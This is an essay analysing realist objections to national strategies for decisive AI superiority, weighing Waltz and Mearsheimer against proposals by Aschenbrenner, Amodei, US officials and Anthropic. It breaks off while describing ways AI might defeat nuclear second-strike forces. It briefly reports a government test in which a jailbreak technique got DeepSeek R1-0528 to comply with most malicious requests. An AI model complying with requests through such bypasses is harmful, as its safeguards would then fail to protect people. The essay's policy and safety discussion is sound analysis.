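# Realist objections to national strategies seeking decisive AI superiority

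## What do strategies of AI superiority propose, and what is the realist objection?

Since 2024, some American AI executives, analysts and officials have urged the United States to build and keep a large lead over China in advanced AI, either alone or leading a group of democracies. They disagree about how large the lead should be and what it is for, but they agree that AI will soon be a major factor in military and economic power. Most of them also think it would be dangerous for an authoritarian state to develop advanced AI first.

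One objection to these strategies comes from realism, the school of international relations that starts from power rather than from ideals or forms of government. Realists argue that a state too strong for any other to check will act on impulse and overreach, even if it is a democracy with good intentions. They also argue that other states will anticipate this and respond by arming themselves, sabotaging the effort or, in the worst case, attacking to stop it, so the drive for superiority creates the insecurity its supporters wanted to escape. Either claim could be true without the other, since rivals might fight to stop a leader that would have behaved well, and a leader might misbehave even if nobody had resisted its rise.

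Both parts draw on structural realism, the theory of the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. It holds that the behaviour of states depends mainly on the distribution of power among them and on the lack of any authority above them. Realists call this lack anarchy, meaning that no world government exists to protect a state or to enforce the promises others make to it. Under anarchy, states tend to balance, which means they build up their own strength or find allies to offset a stronger state. Power is unbalanced when no other state or coalition can offset it. Unipolarity is a system with one great power, such as the one that followed the Soviet collapse in 1991. A unipolar power may still face some checks. Russia kept its nuclear arsenal through the 1990s, so the United States could not have attacked it safely.

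The AI debate takes its term for the most extreme form of superiority, "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The term means a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position.

How states treat a leading power depends a good deal on whether they think they can still stop it. The historian Bret Devereaux writes in *Collections* (2023) that most states gain by opposing the strongest power while balancing remains possible. Past a tipping point, when balancing becomes impossible, they gain by siding with that power, in the hope of surviving as clients with some autonomy. This can reverse, as it did when Assyrian power faltered late in the seventh century BC and the empire's subjects turned on it. Several of the AI strategies amount to a plan for getting past this tipping point before rivals can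 react. The realist worry about rivals' fear applies while a state is trying to pass that point, and the worry about impulse and overreach applies once it has.

### The proposals, 2024 to 2026

The earliest of the proposals is also the most ambitious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wants an American-led alliance of democracies to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with a "healthy lead, say 2 years". He argues that billions of automated scientists working day and night could pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a two-year lead would become a gap of decades in weapons.

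He compares such a lead to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided result, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems improve one another very quickly. He also expects such a lead to defeat a nuclear deterrent, but the Gulf War offers no precedent for that because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

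Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is plain the United States will win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would not interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for safety rules and a regime to stop the most dangerous technology from spreading. He models this on the nuclear bargain, in which Washington offered help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for non-proliferation and backed the arrangement with military power. The offer is partly meant to prevent a last desperate attempt at sabotage. He concedes that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and that whoever holds superintelligence will feel a "terrible temptation" to use it to crush opposition.

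Both realist worries already appear in the essay, and Aschenbrenner accepts them as part of a race he thinks is unavoidable. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which Aschenbrenner listed "whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives" among the things at stake. A reader in Beijing would have to reconcile that remark with the promise of non-interference.

Four months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), taking the name from a RAND Corporation paper then in preparation. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its own supply chain, building quickly, and keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use "robust military superiority"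 as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing than to face a superior foe.

Amodei hopes that the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival. In Waltz's terms, this is close to permanent unipolarity, with a coalition in place of the single great power. Amodei asks only for a temporary lead, whose length he does not specify. Much of his proposal depends on that lead becoming permanent, but he is tentative about this step, writing that the democracies "may be able to parlay" a temporary lead into a lasting one.

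The 2024 essay also differs from Aschenbrenner's on what happens to rival governments. Amodei hopes that AI will help undermine authoritarian rule from within, through information channels that autocrats cannot block and AI advisers as skilled as Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Some readers took this as a plan to change China's government, and one commentary was titled *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argued that it runs against American security interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The fate of rival governments probably matters more than the length of the lead in predicting how rivals will respond.

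Amodei has since shifted his emphasis in both directions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that a democratic coalition with "predominance" in powerful AI could contain autocracies as well as defend itself against them, and he favours giving democratic intelligence services the means to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026, he describes a more open coalition of sovereign states, each with full authority over its own affairs, which would admit any country that meets its standards and would ideally include the whole world. Members would share chips freely with one another and deny them to everyone else. However, one standard requires members to reject AI-powered repression, and on Amodei's own account of how China's government rules, it could not join without changing considerably.

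Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how economic ties with China affect national security. In November 2024 its twelve members unanimously approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose leading recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give the AI industry its top priority rating for supplies.

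The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation sets the goal of "U.S. AGI leadership" but does not specify how large the lead should be, what the United States would do with AGI, or with whom it might share it. A separate chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), gives the commission's reason for seeking a lead, which is that whichever country leads in key technologies, above all those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. The chapter also attributes China's own technology drives, going back to the atomic bomb it tested in 1964, to a long-standing fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers. The commissioners did not consider how an American Manhattan Project for AGI would affect that fear.

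Under the second Trump administration, AI superiority became declared policy. Executive Order 14179 commits the United States to "sustain and enhance" its global AI dominance for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, but its policy statement includes no measure of dominance. The White House followed it in July 2025 with the AI Action Plan, which approaches other countries largely through trade and alliances. Part of the plan concerns leadership in "International AI Diplomacy and Security", and one aim is to promote the export of "the American AI technology stack", the full package of chips, models and software. Other countries would share in American AI mainly as customers and partners. Amodei thinks this view is much too narrow. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, as something that changes the terms on which states compete, and likens selling chips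 to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The military version followed on 9 January 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day. In the strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth orders the armed forces to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" by becoming an "AI-first" force. He sets up seven lead projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management and a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. He also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The aim is to "maintain overmatch", a military term for superiority that an enemy cannot offset.

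Hegseth doesn't specify the size of the lead either, and expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future". He treats allies as a source of access, investment and insight. He offers rivals no terms and proposes no plan for sharing. He puts speed above caution, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which presumably means AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend. In the memorandum, "Hard-Nosed Realism" heads a passage demanding models free of ideological tuning and of any usage limits that would restrict lawful military applications, and is unrelated to Waltz's realism.

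Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, gives the most exact figure. It sets out two scenarios for the competition that year. It puts American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones and argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then not match a model that American labs release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The proposed means are tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and exports of American AI to the rest of the world. In the bad scenario, Washington does not take these steps, or even loosens its controls, and Chinese labs are about level with American ones.

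Anthropic's argument relies mainly on chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another that stricter controls would leave the United States with about eleven times the computing power of China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with the labs that such controls would slow, which is a reason to check these estimates against other sources. Anthropic wants a US lead so that democracies can write the rules for AI and reach "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best when the United States is well ahead.

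### Staying ahead, military dominance and decisive advantage

Talk of winning the AI race conflates three aims, which differ in what a rival could still do. Staying ahead means having better AI than anyone else at a given moment, though a rival can still catch up, defend itself and retaliate. Military dominance is the ability to defeat any rival's forces in battle. A dominated state would lose a conventional war, but it might still deter one if it had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, as Russia did in the 1990s. A decisive strategic advantage leaves a rival unable to catch up or retaliate.

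The realist objection applies most strongly to seeking a decisive advantage, since that is unbalanced power in the full sense. Aschenbrenner openly calls for such an advantage, and Hegseth calls for dominance. The commissioners wanted the United States to reach AGI first but left open how much the first mover would gain, so it is unclear whether they sought more than staying ahead. The aims in Amodei's 2024 essay escalate from a temporary lead to military superiority as a means of coercion, and then to a world in which the contest for superiority never reopens.

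Anthropic's 2026 paper ranks lowest on this scale. It says that calling the competition a race gives "the false impression that there is a finish line" after which one side has won for good, and it predicts an "ongoing contest for advantage" instead. The realist objection applies less fully to this strategy, because the strategy does not seek the condition that Waltz feared and a rival that expects to stay in the contest has less reason to take desperate measures. The objection still applies, because the contest may not last long if one side keeps pulling further ahead. The paper's favourable scenario includes a "commanding and expanding lead", an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters aggression, and a cycle in which the lead and the coalition strengthen each other.

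Anthropic's upper figure of 24 months matches the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner believes would bring "complete dominance". Amodei has written that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. How much advantage a given lead brings depends on how fast AI advances and how quickly better models turn into better weapons. Two years is a commercial edge if both happen slowly, but if they happen as fast as Anthropic expects, a government that sincerely wants only to stay ahead could end up with a far greater advantage than it sought.

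A rival cannot tell from the size of a state's AI lead what that state intends, so it has to guess. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which one state takes steps it considers defensive, another sees them as aggressive, and both arm. In a critique circulated under the title *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, the magazine Current Affairs faulted Amodei for leaving this idea out altogether and argued that he makes the danger he fears more likely by stressing hostility to China over cooperation. The magazine is right about the gap in his argument, but it does not answer his reasons for wanting the lead, which are serious.

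### Why proponents want a wide lead

The most serious of these reasons is the fear that AI could make tyranny permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, guards and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, look away or leak information. Aschenbrenner points out that a robotic army and police force could obey one leader perfectly, ending coups and popular revolts. Amodei also warns of surveillance that could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications and find pockets of disloyalty before they grow, and of personal AI agents that could influence a citizen's opinions over years. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and China's sale of such tools to other autocrats.

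Past tyrannies ended through defeat, revolt, reform or the death of the tyrant. If a tyranny backed by AI might not end, even a modest chance of one could outweigh a good deal of American misconduct, which voters and courts can in principle correct. Amodei also writes that a country without comparable AI would be "outsmarted at every turn" by one that had it. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, the first country to get well ahead may be impossible to catch. On this view, someone may gain unbalanced power whatever the United States does, and the only open question is who that will be.

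Amodei also argues that a balance of power would protect states from one another but would not protect people from their own governments, which is a particular problem for realists. If several powers held equally strong AI and none could overpower the others, each could still crush its own population, as the three superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Waltz's theory concerns relations between states, so a realist can accept this and still hold that unbalanced power is dangerous. But someone who cares mainly about freedom within states will weigh the dangers of unbalanced power and domestic repression differently.

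Proponents also argue that a wide lead gives the builders of superintelligence time for safety. They may need to pause partway, say for six months, to make sure they can control what they have made, or to shift much of their computing power from making systems stronger to making them safe. Aschenbrenner calls this cashing in part of the lead. A country two years ahead can do this, but a country two months ahead would probably press on for fear of its rival. Anthropic describes the same pressure on companies, which release products with less testing when a competitor is close, and on governments, which hesitate to regulate.

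They support the argument with evidence about Chinese practice. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when tested with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. These large differences suggest that it matters whose models lead, but they are not evidence that a longer lead would make the leader more careful. The leader would have to choose to use its lead for caution, and Hegseth, who believes his country is ahead, makes the opposite choice in his memorandum.

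Proponents also expect the lead to make bargaining possible. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty between equals "fanciful" because, if a few months' advantage could be decisive, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. In his view, a clear leader could set rules and reward others for following them. Amodei is also sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thinks biological weapons may be an exception because dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either.

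Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among those most likely to abuse powerful AI, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of the AI companies. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. These limits mostly protect citizens from their own governments. He says much less about how the coalition should treat other states once it is ahead, though he suggests that certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity. Yet Waltz expected a state with unchecked power to behave badly abroad, however good its institutions at home.

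## Why did Kenneth Waltz think unchecked power is dangerous even in good hands?

Kenneth Waltz set out his theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In *Kenneth Waltz, 1924–2013*, Lynn-Jones (2013) called him arguably the most influential scholar of international relations of the past half-century. His warning about unchecked power comes mostly from two later articles on the world after the Cold War. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he observed that no other country held the United States in check any longer, and he expected others to bring American power back into balance, alone or together. He gave the fuller argument in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000).

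Waltz thought that even a decent government can be dangerous because of the position its country occupies. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he rejects the assumption that an innate lust for power is enough to cause war, and adds the effects of structure, meaning anarchy and the distribution of power. His argument differs from the old saying that power corrupts because it doesn't require anyone in a dominant state to become greedy or cruel.

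### The argument in steps

Waltz did not number his premises. A numbered version of the 2000 argument, including the assumptions he carried over from 1979, runs roughly like this:

1. States live under anarchy, so only the power of other states can reliably hold a state back.
2. A serious and lasting outside threat disciplines a state's foreign policy, because mistakes could cost the state its security.
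3. A dominant power faces no such threat.
4. Therefore domestic impulses can take over its foreign policy.
5. A dominant power also takes on too many tasks beyond its borders, which weakens it in the long run.
6. It believes that it acts for peace and justice, but it defines these to its own liking, and other states may have different preferences and interests.
7. Therefore even a dominant power with good intentions will sometimes frighten or harm others.
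8. If it behaves moderately now, weaker states still cannot be sure that it will do so later.
9. Therefore unbalanced power is a potential danger to others, whoever holds it.
10. Some of the states in danger will build up their strength or form alliances, and therefore a balance of power will one day return.

Waltz gives two reasons why unipolarity is the least durable arrangement of power. First, dominant powers overextend themselves and decline through their own mistakes. Second, weaker states worry about the future, so they may start to arm or look for allies even if the dominant power has made no mistakes.

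Waltz warned that unbalanced power endangers others and predicted that a new balance would form. Someone could accept the warning and doubt the prediction. The warning becomes more serious if the prediction is wrong, because the imbalance Waltz feared would then last.

Waltz also used the word "unbalanced" rather loosely, applying it to the United States of the 1990s despite Russia's nuclear arsenal. In 1993 he argued that bipolarity, a system with two great powers, survived in an altered form because Russia could still take care of itself. He thought a few Chinese missiles would probably deter an American attack too, since no president would risk losing Seattle or San Francisco. The dominance that worried him was therefore much milder than a decisive strategic advantage.

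### Capricious policy and overextension

Waltz uses "capricious" to mean that a country's policy becomes "sporadic and self-willed" when few of its vital interests are in danger. Such a country may do too much abroad, do too little, or change course halfway.

He contrasts this with the Cold War. For almost half a century the Soviet threat gave American policy a fixed purpose. Other countries could rely on American protection because protecting them seemed to serve American security, though even then Western Europeans wondered whether Washington would risk its own cities for theirs. Once the Soviet Union had gone, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he was running out of enemies and was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung". Waltz concludes that "absence of threat permits policy to become capricious". He claims only that nothing outside the country then prevents caprice,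 not that caprice must follow.

Waltz's example is Bosnia. Yugoslavia's collapse led to genocidal war, and in his account the United States failed to respond until Senator Robert Dole moved to make Bosnia an issue in the coming presidential election. It then acted mainly to preserve its leadership in Europe rather than for its own security. Waltz thinks this one example is enough, and it does show that domestic politics can decide when a dominant power acts. But Bosnians suffered while the United States stayed out, and its late intervention helped end the war, so the case is better evidence that a dominant power is unreliable than that it is dangerous.

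Waltz's other example is the expansion of NATO, which he attributes to American electoral politics, lobbying by the arms industry and a sincere wish to nurture new democracies. He concludes more generally that without counterweights "a country's internal impulses prevail", including liberal ones.

The Cold War is a problem for the idea that an outside threat disciplines policy. The United States sent 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic and undermined Salvador Allende's elected government in Chile while the Soviet threat was at its most constant, and Waltz himself mentions both cases. The threat seems to have made American policy steady but not restrained, at least towards weak countries.

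Waltz could answer that nobody in the Western Hemisphere could offset American power, even when the Soviet Union was offsetting it in Europe. He writes that a century of American behaviour in Central America gives little evidence of self-restraint where no countervailing power exists. This is a better test than Bosnia because it compares the same country, with the same institutions, where its power was offset and where it wasn't. Fear of communism complicates the comparison, since it drove many of the later interventions, but American interventions in the region began long before the Cold War.

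On overextension, Waltz relies on Ted Robert Gurr's study of 336 political systems. Gurr agreed with an earlier writer, Robert Wesson, that empires decay mainly because they misuse their power, and that misuse "follows inevitably from its concentration". Waltz adds that expansion tends to continue once it has begun, citing republican Rome, tsarist Russia and liberal Britain. These states had very different governments, which supports his view that the form of government is not the main cause. But all three expanded for generations before they declined, so although overextension may well ruin a dominant power eventually, its neighbours could spend a long time under its control first.

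### Why good intentions do not reassure others

Waltz grants that American leaders meant well, but he objects that the powerful get to decide what peace, justice and well-being mean. He quotes a senior official on the Reagan administration's debate over whether the United States had the right to dictate another country's form of government. The administration concluded that it had no right to subvert a democracy but did have a right to act against an undemocratic government.

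Under that rule, the stronger state also decides which governments count as democracies, and Waltz thinks this judgement changes easily. Some American scholars once regarded imperial Germany as a model democratic state, with wide suffrage, honest elections and a free press. After August 1914, people in Britain, France and the United States decided that it had not been the right kind of democracy.

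Waltz also argues that the two superpowers behaved alike. In *America as a Model for the World?* (1991), he pointed out that in the early 1960s the United States began the largest peacetime military build-up yet seen, when it was already well ahead in strategic weapons and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was trying to cut his conventional forces. The Soviet Union soon followed the American example. In the 1993 article, Waltz cites a count by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan of how often each side used its armed forces to intervene in other countries' affairs. Over roughly thirty years from 1946, the United States did so about twice as often as the Soviet Union. Each superpower also tried to remake other countries in its own image. Waltz reasons that if a liberal democracy and a communist dictatorship behaved so similarly in similar positions, position must explain a good deal of what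 states do.

This is good evidence about arming and intervening, but Waltz says less about how the superpowers treated their allies. The United States did not invade France when it left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, but the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when they tried to act more independently. The character of the dominant state therefore mattered greatly to its allies. The two superpowers also checked each other, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence about an unchecked power.

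Another objection to the argument about definitions is that a powerful state that defines justice to its own liking may still have the better definition. Waltz's "others" are states, which in practice means governments, and people living under a dictator may prefer a foreign democracy's idea of justice to their ruler's. Waltz answers that a good cause removes reasons to stop. If the world is safe for democracy only once every country is democratic, he writes, "then all means are permitted and to use them becomes a duty". A government that wanted only territory or money might at least stop when its losses grew too large.

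Weaker states also have to think about later governments, because under anarchy they cannot know that a friendly state will not later become an enemy. Waltz quotes Immanuel Kant's view that a neighbour's power alone may injure a weaker country "prior to any action at all". This is the most important step in the case against well-meaning dominance, because it holds even if the dominant power has never done anything wrong.

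Waltz's historical examples are weakest as evidence that states would resist even a dominant power that behaved moderately. He lists the reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, but in his own words these men made a "drive for dominance". His account of 1914 supports this better. Germany feared Russia's growing industry and population, Britain and France feared Germany's, and all of them worried about what the others would be able to do later.

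Waltz also gives an example in which moderation worked. Prussia took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866, and Austria-Hungary became Germany's ally in 1879. In contrast, Germany took Alsace and most of Lorraine from France in 1871, and France remained hostile. Weaker states may always worry about a stronger one, but how it treats them apparently affects how they respond. However, Prussia was not dominant in 1866 and Austria had other powers to fear, so a state with no rivals might find it harder to win over those it had defeated.

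### The comparison with constitutional checks and balances

Waltz reminds his readers that America's founders warned against power without checks and balances, and asks whether unbalanced power is any less dangerous between states than within them. The comparison is effective because American readers already accept the need for checks at home. The founders divided power because they could not know who would hold it later, not because they expected every president to be a tyrant, and Waltz makes the same case about powerful states.

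A country's internal checks mainly protect its own people. A defender of American dominance could point out that Congress, courts and voters can all restrain a president abroad, and they sometimes do, but they answer to Americans. A foreigner harmed by an American policy cannot vote against it and will rarely get far in an American court. Domestic politics can also make foreign policy worse. Waltz argues that Germany before 1914 pursued policies "bound to frighten both Britain and Russia" because competing domestic interests demanded them.

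The comparison with domestic checks and balances is less useful for deciding how to limit a state's power. When Congress blocks a president, both usually act under a constitution they both accept, and courts can settle the dispute. States check one another by arming, forming alliances and sometimes fighting. The coalitions Waltz cites restored a balance, but only through some of the worst wars in European history. So even if unchecked power is dangerous, it doesn't follow that checking it this way is safer.

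The founders also had to decide how the thirteen American states would relate to one another, and they chose a union with a common government over a balance of power. The checks and balances operated inside that union. Waltz himself quotes Alexander Hamilton's case for union in *The Federalist*. Hamilton thought the states could not live together peacefully as separate republics, because there had been "almost as many popular as royal wars". The founders' example could equally support a world federation, or a single leading power that kept the peace. Waltz's comparison gives a good reason to distrust unaccountable power, but his preference for a balance among independent states needs a separate defence.

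### What Waltz concedes

Waltz writes that structures, including the distribution of power among states, "shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states". A state stronger than any other has little to fear in the short run, so it can decide for itself whether to give way to these pressures. His theory is therefore least able to predict the behaviour of the dominant state, which is the one he warns about. Such a state might choose forbearance. Waltz ended the 1993 article by hoping that the United States would, but added that he "would not bet on it".

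He also concedes that balancing is not inevitable. A dominant power can suppress it, as he thinks the United States did in Europe. One European diplomat explained that Europeans could accept American leadership but not leadership by one of their own. Weak and divided states may also be unable to combine against a stronger one, as has long been the case in the Western Hemisphere. Other states side with the stronger power because this is less demanding and promises rewards. Waltz expects only a strong tendency among major states to balance when they have to.

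Waltz could not say when a new balance of power would form. He attributed the delay after the Cold War to a lack of other great powers to form one. Earlier great wars had left several standing, but the Cold War left only the United States. He thought the new balance would come "in the blink of an eye" by historical standards.

When Waltz offered dates, his record was mixed. In 1964 he predicted that the bipolar system would last until the end of the century, which was about a decade too long if the system ended with the Soviet Union. In 1993 he thought that Japan, China, and Germany or a West European state might become great powers within ten or twenty years. Only China has clearly done so. In 2000 he judged that Japan was closer than China to becoming a great power and would eventually lose its inhibitions about nuclear weapons, but Japan still had no nuclear weapons a quarter of a century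 later.

Other scholars have tried to explain the delay. Layne, a realist who had also predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise, describes forms of balancing that don't require armies. In "soft balancing", states use diplomacy, international institutions and law to constrain the dominant power. In "economic prebalancing", they put off a risky arms build-up while they try to close the economic and technological gap. These ideas are plausible, but they make the forecast harder to refute, because critics will struggle to find a period without balancing if it includes trade policy and votes at the United Nations.

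*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), a review essay on four books about the theory, is blunter. It concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, and that a weak version might hold up, but only if it separates the mechanisms Waltz described from his predictions about the system as a whole.

A prediction without a date can guide some policy decisions better than others. Engineers cannot say when the next earthquake will come, but they can still tell a city to strengthen its buildings, because stronger buildings will help whenever it does. Waltz's forecast that a balance of power will return is similarly useful to a dominant power tempted to make enemies it will regret once others catch up. It is much less useful to a government deciding whether to race for lasting superiority, because that decision depends on timing. A government that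 believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead of about two years could be decisive will not change course because a balance might return in thirty. Waltz's warning that unbalanced power is dangerous does not depend on when the balance returns, because the danger lasts as long as the imbalance does.

### Mearsheimer on reckless states

The most searching criticism comes from another realist, John Mearsheimer, who believes that even perfectly rational states would compete dangerously for power. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) points out that Waltz never assumed that states are rational. Waltz wrote in his 1979 book that his theory "requires no assumptions of rationality". He relied instead on selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise and those that ignore them tend to fall behind. A state can act foolishly for some time before it suffers the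 consequences. Waltz wrote elsewhere, "Historically, dominant powers have behaved badly."

This helps explain why Waltz expected unchecked states to act capriciously. If states learn prudence from competition, a state without serious competitors will learn it slowly. It can carry on for years after mistakes that would ruin a weaker country.

Mearsheimer's first objection is that the states that are supposed to balance can be foolish too. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance effectively against Germany in the 1930s, and Hitler nearly knocked the Soviet Union out of the war in the autumn of 1941. Mearsheimer also cites three cases in which a state achieved hegemony because no effective coalition formed against it: Rome, China under the Ch'in dynasty, and the United States, which came to dominate the Americas in the 1800s. This objection is a serious problem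 for Waltz's forecast, but it makes his warning more urgent, because a state bidding for dominance might succeed.

Mearsheimer's other main objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use Waltz to argue against strategies of superiority. If any great power may turn reckless, a sensible state has good reason to become much stronger than its rivals, and perhaps even to fight a preventive war against a rising one. Mearsheimer applies this to China, arguing that on Waltz's own assumptions it makes sense for the United States to "pursue risky policies" to keep its advantage, because China may behave badly once it is powerful enough. He does not go as far as recommending a bid for hegemony, which Waltz considered self-defeating.

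Chinese officials could reason the same way about the United States, so each side would have grounds to seek superiority and to fear the other's. Waltz's claim that nobody can trust a dominant power's future conduct is not enough reason for a government to give up its lead if it expects a rival to take the lead instead. The case for giving it up also depends on his claim that a bid for dominance provokes the opposition that defeats it, and Mearsheimer's examples show that this does not always happen.

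Mearsheimer suggests that Waltz's theory works best as advice about how states should behave. He compares Waltz to Adam Smith, who argued for free trade when most governments were committed to restricting it. Smith described those governments' behavior poorly but gave them good reasons to change it. If Waltz is offering advice, it matters less that he cannot say when a balance of power will return, because he is warning strong states about the harm their imprudence is likely to do them. However, a dominant power can ignore this advice for longer than any other state.

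## Would AI superiority remove the outside checks on the leading state?

Waltz warned about a state that no other state can check, so his argument matters most if AI can produce one. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, describes two possible outcomes. If AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world, because attacking a nuclear rival would still be suicidal. If AI undermines nuclear deterrence, it gravely threatens international security no matter who wins.

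Waltz's forecast of a new balance and his warning that nothing outside the country disciplines the leader's policy fit different outcomes. With a partial lead, rivals can still arm, form alliances and retaliate, so the forecast applies. But the leader then has something to fear, which weakens the warning. With a decisive lead, the leader has nothing to fear and the warning is strongest, but the forecast fails because nobody has the means to balance against the leader. So a critic of AI superiority can't use both at full strength against the same lead.

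A decisive lead would also take the world outside the conditions Waltz's theory describes. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that a state with such a lead could turn anarchy into hierarchy, an order with one authority above all others. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi (2011) points out that Waltz dismissed the possibility of hegemony, despite cases like those Mearsheimer cites.

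### The security curve

Fiammenghi's own model covers both outcomes. It starts from Waltz's 1988 remark that too little strength may invite attack, while too much may lead other states to arm and join forces. Fiammenghi measures a state's power by its share of all states' capabilities, and its security by its probability of survival. A weak state that grows becomes safer, because it can deter enemies and attract allies. Once it is strong enough, its allies begin to worry more about its control over them than about their common enemy. Some leave, neutral states join the other side, and further growth makes the state less safe. If it keeps growing, it may pass the tipping point that Devereaux describes, after which other states side with it and its security rises again.

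France was the strongest power in Europe in 1807, but it was less secure than in 1739, when its lead was smaller. Germany was also much stronger but less secure in 1905 than it had been under Bismarck in 1887. Macedonia and Rome, however, grew too strong for the Greek city-states to stop.

Fiammenghi estimates that security starts to fall when a state holds about one-third of the military resources in the system, a figure he takes from Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of European land powers. He thinks balancing becomes hopeless at about 45%, rather than 50%, because he follows William Wohlforth's argument in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that alliances are always somewhat inefficient. When the leading state holds 45%, its rivals hold 55% between them, so his estimate implies that they waste a little over 18% of their combined strength.

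Wohlforth disputed Waltz's view that unipolarity is the least durable arrangement of power, arguing that if one state is far enough ahead, rivals are discouraged from opposing it because doing so would be futile. Fiammenghi agrees that the United States had passed this point by the end of the Cold War, which would explain why no coalition formed against it. But the United States got there largely by accident, when its only equal, the Soviet Union, collapsed. A government seeking a decisive advantage in AI would have to pass deliberately, while its rivals watched, through the dangerous stage where it is strong enough to alarm them but not strong enough to make opposing it futile. Fiammenghi allows that balancing can fail if a state rises too fast for others to organise, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to cause such a rise.

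The thresholds are rough and may not apply to AI. Levy and Thompson later found that states seldom balanced against the leading naval power, and did so even less as it grew stronger, apparently because a distant fleet threatened them less than a large army next door. The United States has also benefited from being distant, but AI-enabled cyberattacks could reach any country.

It is also unclear which capabilities to count. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of AI computing power, in May 2025, and China had 15%. That lead does not put the United States beyond challenge, because computing power is not the same as military power, and a few nuclear weapons can protect a state with almost no share of the world's power. The United States and South Korea cannot safely invade North Korea, even though their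 combined economy is about a thousand times the size of its economy. Whether an AI leader would be beyond challenge therefore depends mostly on whether its rivals' nuclear forces could survive an attack.

### What AI would have to do to a nuclear arsenal

A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed how AI might affect this capability in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, and described three ways to defeat it. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons before the rival could use them (a "splendid first strike"), disable the systems that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles that the rival fired back.

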